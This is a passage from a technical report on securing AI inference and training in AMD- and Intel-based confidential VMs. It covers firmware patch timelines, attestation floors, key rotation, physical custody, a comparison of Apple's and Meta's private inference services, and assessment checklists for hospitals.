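| Fabricked | None | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| StackWarp (EPYC 9005) | 14 July 2025 | 30 June 2025 | January 2026 |
| Skyfall | 12 August 2026 | Planned for November 2026 | November 2026 |
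| Mior | 12 August 2026 | Planned for December 2026 | November 2026 |

Platform firmware was due about three months after the first fix for Skyfall and about four months after the first fix for Mior. For StackWarp, AMD offered microcode and platform firmware as alternatives, so an operator could install the microcode without waiting for its server maker. If that is also true of Mior and Skyfall, an operator who acted in August was protected for three months before the attacks became public. A customer should ask AMD to confirm this before relying on the August fixes alone.

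AMD's dates also leave out the time the server maker takes to build and test a BIOS update, and the time the operator takes to install it and restart the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that when RMPocalypse became public in October 2025, Microsoft was still working on a fix for Azure's AMD clusters and affected Supermicro boards needed a new BIOS.

A fix can also be incomplete. *SKYFALL* exploited gaps in AMD's protections against the earlier Transient Scheduler Attacks, so a customer who had required every available update was still exposed.

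### What a customer could have done meanwhile

The most useful precaution was to require recent firmware even when no flaw in the older version had been published. If a key server had refused any machine more than 60 days behind AMD's latest release, the deadline for installing the Fabricked fix would have fallen between 25 January and 13 February 2026, depending on the processor. That is at least two months before AMD published the flaw. The same rule would have helped against Staleus, because AMD fixed that type of flaw in the same platform releases. AMD lists no separate attestation value for Staleus, so the best available sign that a machine has the fix is that it meets the minimum value for Fabricked.

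Some flaws have a workaround. For StackWarp, Zhang and colleagues advised operators to turn off SMT temporarily for guests that particularly needed integrity.

Mior has no such setting, which leaves the customer to move or postpone the job. Moving to Intel avoids AMD's secure processor, and *Staleus* confirms that at least that attack does not apply to TDX. But TDX has its own flaws, as Intel's critical bugs in the same month showed. An inference service with ordinary business data might reasonably keep running on AMD while it waits. A developer about to upload unreleased weights could wait a few weeks or use its own machines.

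Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to verify with their cloud provider that it has installed the new firmware. That is sensible if the danger is an intruder in an honest provider's network, but a hostile provider can lie or leave one server unpatched for its own use. A customer with a hostile provider stays exposed until the customer's key server starts rejecting the old firmware version, regardless of when AMD released the fix.

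### Re-attesting running jobs and replacing keys

A new floor protects future key releases, but guests that are already running still have their keys. After a serious disclosure, the customer has to work through them:

1. Stop releasing keys to machines below the new floor.
2. Ask every running guest for a new report with a fresh nonce. AMD's reports also include the firmware version at launch. If the launch version is below the floor, the host may have tampered with the guest before updating the firmware, so the guest needs replacing even if its current version is acceptable.
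3. Start replacements on patched machines. An inference service can do this one server at a time. A training run has to save a checkpoint and stop.
4. Let the old guests' approvals expire, so that honest guests shut down even if the host blocks the customer's messages.
5. Replace every secret the old guests held, including TLS keys, disk keys and passwords.

Some fixes do not take effect in a guest until it restarts. In November 2026, Google Cloud told customers with virtual machines on AMD's Zen 5 servers to install operating system patches and then stop and start each machine, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). The three flaws behind the warning let one process in a guest spy on another, so they matter most where a guest runs code from several parties. A long training run could easily go weeks without the restart that such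 a fix requires.

Revocation cannot recall weights that a host has already copied in plaintext, and a guest under the host's control can ignore an expired approval. Changing a disk key protects only files encrypted after the change, because the host may have kept the old files and can open them if it stole the old key. A stolen TLS key remains useful until clients stop accepting its certificate. Certificates that last a day limit this damage better than ones that last a year, because the host can block a client from checking a revocation list.

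### Jobs that ran before the fix

Finding no sign of an attack is weak evidence that none occurred, because a guest cannot detect Fabricked and a DDRop attacker can restore the original memory afterwards. The customer's assumptions should depend on who controlled the host and what the job handled.

A hospital might have fine-tuned a model on patient records in January 2026, on a server without the Fabricked fix. If it fears only intruders, it can ask whether anyone broke into the provider's management systems that month. If it does not trust the provider, it should assume that the provider could have read the records. It can change its passwords, but that would not undo any disclosure of patients' medical histories. It may also have to consider whether it has a legal duty to report a breach.

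The attestation report from that server no longer proves which program trained the model, because an attacker could have used Fabricked to forge the launch measurement. If the hospital kept the data, the seeds and some checkpoints, it can check the model by replaying a sample of training steps on another machine. If it kept only the final weights and the report, it can either retrain the model or accept the risk.

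The customer can make this decision quickly only if it has a record of every job, with the chip's identity, all the firmware versions and flags, the launch measurement, and the start and end times. It should keep that record outside the host. When a new bulletin comes out, the customer can then search the record for the affected jobs instead of having to treat every job from the period as exposed.

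### Physical custody

Firmware updates don't protect against interposers, which Chuang and colleagues used to attack fully updated machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the DDRop board takes minutes to install, so an unsupervised repair gives an attacker enough time to install one.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) summarises the security levels proposed by RAND, an American research organisation. The top two levels, for models whose theft would be dangerous, require a TEE that protects against physical attacks. AMD and Intel exclude most such attacks from their threat models, so a confidential VM cannot meet that requirement without strong control of the building and the hardware.

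The operator should record the serial numbers of the processors and memory modules, inspect each server on arrival, seal it, and require two people to be present whenever anyone opens it. The customer's key server then accepts only the recorded processors. In an audit of a developer's own data centre, someone independent of the developer has to hold the seals and witness the repairs.

After an unexplained visit to a machine, the customer should remove its processor from the list until the manufacturer has revoked the old attestation key and issued a new one, or permanently if the manufacturer can't. This is necessary even if the customer finds and removes an interposer, because the intruder may already have copied the key and could use it to sign false reports elsewhere.

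### A published design and two running services

*Confidential Inference Systems*, which the AI security company Pattern Labs wrote with Anthropic, describes a "reference design" rather than a running service. Its examples of working systems are other people's projects, so the paper is not evidence of how Anthropic protects its users' conversations today. It does not cover training or the connections between accelerators.

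The design is still useful for judging other services, especially on operator access. An operator who cannot log in to a guest can usually still use the control plane, the administrative tools for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring a service. Duplicating a service is enough for a forking attack, so a promise of "no operator access" needs to cover the control plane too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Amazon's Nitro System as a case where the provider's service terms rule out operator access and an outside party has verified the design.

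They also make it optional for users to verify the software that handles their data. Without that check, users have to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud provider. A hospital should treat the check as compulsory.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp are both in operation. The table is based on Apple's 2024 description of its service, Meta's 2025 description of its own, and the Trail of Bits audit of Meta's service.

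| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's own chips | AMD SEV-SNP guests and NVIDIA GPUs |
| Software images | Apple publishes each production image, and phones refuse servers whose software is not in a public log | Meta logs image hashes with an outside party, but outsiders could not fully rebuild the images at the time of the audit |
| Operator access | No remote login or general-purpose logging | No remote login |
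| Physical custody | Apple inspects and seals servers, with an outside observer for part of the process | Meta accepts only listed processors and publishes their identities |
| Outside review | Researchers can test the software and earn rewards of up to $1 million | Trail of Bits found 28 issues, of which Meta fixed 16 fully and 4 partly before launch |

Apple has a stronger arrangement than Meta for custody and published software. Apple would have to leave evidence in its public log to run a modified image, although someone would still have to examine that image. But Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts Apple has no separate manufacturer to rely on. Meta's use of AMD and NVIDIA hardware divides that trust among three companies, but it also leaves the service open to the attacks on SEV-SNP described earlier.

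Meta's audit is more specific evidence than a bug bounty, because it lists the flaws found and which ones Meta fixed. A bug bounty invites researchers to look for flaws but doesn't show which parts they examined. However, the audit missed the relay attacks described earlier. A customer should ask for the hash of the image the auditors examined and check whether the service still runs it. If the image has changed, the customer needs a list of the changes and a review of any that affect attestation, keys or logging.

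### Assessing an inference service

Suppose a hospital wants to send patients' questions to a model on a rented cloud server. It should go through the checks below in order and stop at the first failure, because later checks often depend on earlier ones. For example, a correct launch measurement is weak evidence of what software was launched if the attestation key may have been stolen.

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Sign of failure |
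|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is the adversary? | A written threat model that covers the operator, the model's owner and whoever controls key release | Physical attacks or side channels are "out of scope" and nobody else is responsible for them |
| 2. Where is the machine, and who can open it? | A list of approved processors, with independent records of inspections and repairs | The key server accepts any genuine processor |
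| 3. Is the firmware recent enough? | Floors for each processor series and component, plus the required flags | A test machine below the floor receives a key |
| 4. What software is running? | A reviewed image that outsiders can rebuild with the same hash, covering settings and weights | The guest loads unmeasured settings after launch |
| 5. Is the GPU genuine and connected to this guest? | The guest's report includes a hash of the GPU report it checked | Two separate reports that share only a nonce |
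| 6. Does the user's connection end inside the guest? | Attestation after the handshake, tied to the connection's shared secret | A load balancer decrypts the traffic, or a relay test succeeds |
| 7. What can the host learn by watching? | Leak tests of the tokenizer, filters and network traffic | The provider tested only its cryptographic code |
| 8. Can the host repeat or rewind requests? | A test in which the service rejects an old disk image and a second copy | The query quota returns to its earlier value |
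| 9. Can the customer withdraw trust? | A drill in which old guests lose their approval by the promised deadline | A guest below the new floor continues to answer |

The hospital should repeat steps 3 and 9 after every serious bulletin, and step 4 whenever the image changes. It should repeat step 2 after any repair.

### Assessing a training run on many servers

Every server in a training run needs the same checks, and a larger run is more likely to include a vulnerable one. If 1% of a provider's servers have missed an update, the chance that a random selection of 128 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. In synchronous training, each server's gradients affect all the weights, so one compromised server can damage the whole model. It can also leak any weights it holds.

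Suppose several hospitals supply records to a developer who trains a model on 128 rented servers. After steps 1 to 5 above, they should ask:

| Question | Acceptable evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did everyone fix the inputs before the run? | Published hashes of the data, code, settings and starting weights, with a seed drawn afterwards | The developer chose the seed, or changed the data after seeing it |
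| 2. Did every server pass the checks? | A report and a separate key release for each server, including replacements | One server joined without attestation, or a shared master key admits any server |
| 3. Is traffic between GPUs and between servers protected? | Encryption on every link, with tests for altered, replayed and missing messages | Hopper GPUs exchange data over unencrypted NVLink, or network encryption ends on the host |
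| 4. Can delays change the model? | The program waits for every gradient, or rejects stale ones and records each omission | The program silently skips slow servers |
| 5. Can the host restore an old checkpoint? | Checkpoint numbers in a store outside the host's control, and a failed attempt to load an old file | Training resumes from the old file |
| 6. Does the record cover all the work? | A registered run, a signed entry for each step and a final count | Missing steps, or computing time that nobody can explain |
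| 7. Do the recorded steps produce the recorded weights? | An independent party replays a random sample on separate hardware | A difference larger than normal rounding can explain |
| 8. Could someone check the run again after a new flaw? | Saved data, seeds, checkpoints and firmware records for every server | Only the final model and its attestation reports remain |

The hospitals have to agree on step 8 before training starts, because nobody can recreate a deleted checkpoint. They also need to decide who stores the checkpoints, since a full set is as valuable to a thief as the model.
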